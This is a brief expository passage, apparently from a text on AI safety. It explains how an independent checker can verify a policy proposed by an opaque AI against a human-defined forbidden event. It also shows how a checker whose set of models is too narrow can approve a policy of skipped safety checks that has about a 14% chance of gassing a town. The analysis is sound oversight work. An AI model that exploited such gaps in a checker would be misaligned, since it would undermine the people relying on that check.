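Having a checker examine the policy that an AI proposes avoids several of the objections. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the checker examines only the policy. Checking one policy is usually much easier than finding the best one. When Murphy chooses separately in each state, the checker needs only a simple form of dynamic programming with the agent's actions fixed. The plan also explicitly requires people to define the forbidden event.

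The plan still needs a frugal language in which people can describe a large plant and a computer can calculate the risks. The plan also depends on the set of models being wide enough. If the real chance of venting after a skipped check is 0.003, the policy with 52 skipped checks has about a 14% chance of gassing the town, even though the checker correctly approved it. The designers could widen the range, but with an upper limit of 0.003 the same ceiling allows only 35 skipped checks a year, and with an upper limit of 0.1 it allows one.
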